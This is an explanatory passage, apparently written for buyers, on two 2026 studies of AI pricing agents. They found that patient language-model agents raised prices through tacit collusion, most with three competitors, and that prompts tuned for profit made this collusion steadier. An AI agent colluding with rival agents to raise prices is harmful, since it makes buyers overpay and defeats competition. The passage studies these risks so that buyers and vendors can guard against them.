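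The number of competitors matters a great deal in a repeated pricing experiment that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes. Agents that cared only about immediate profit did not collude. Patient ones, which also valued future profit, raised prices as follows:

| Competing agents | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

A buyer that treats three bids as enough competition could overpay if the same three suppliers' agents bid against each other every month. Inviting five bids might take a little more time but save a good deal of money. However, agents have less chance to learn from one another in a sealed bid for a single contract than they did in this experiment.

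Collusion broke down completely when the researchers set language models against Q-learning agents, which use an older method of learning by trial and error. The Q-learning agents could not interpret the language models' pricing patterns, and both moved towards competitive prices. If one vendor supplied the agents for every bidder, the market would lose whatever protection such differences provide. The experiment did not test whether language models from different companies would also fail to collude.

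A supplier may even unintentionally train its agent to collude. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose instructions researchers repeatedly revised to increase profit. The revised instructions led to steadier tacit collusion through strategies such as keeping a constant discount relative to rivals, and these strategies carried over to markets that were new to the agents. A vendor that offers to tune a bidding agent for profit should test copies of the agent against each other before selling it to competing bidders. The vendor could do this more easily than its customers, who would each have only their own agent to examine.
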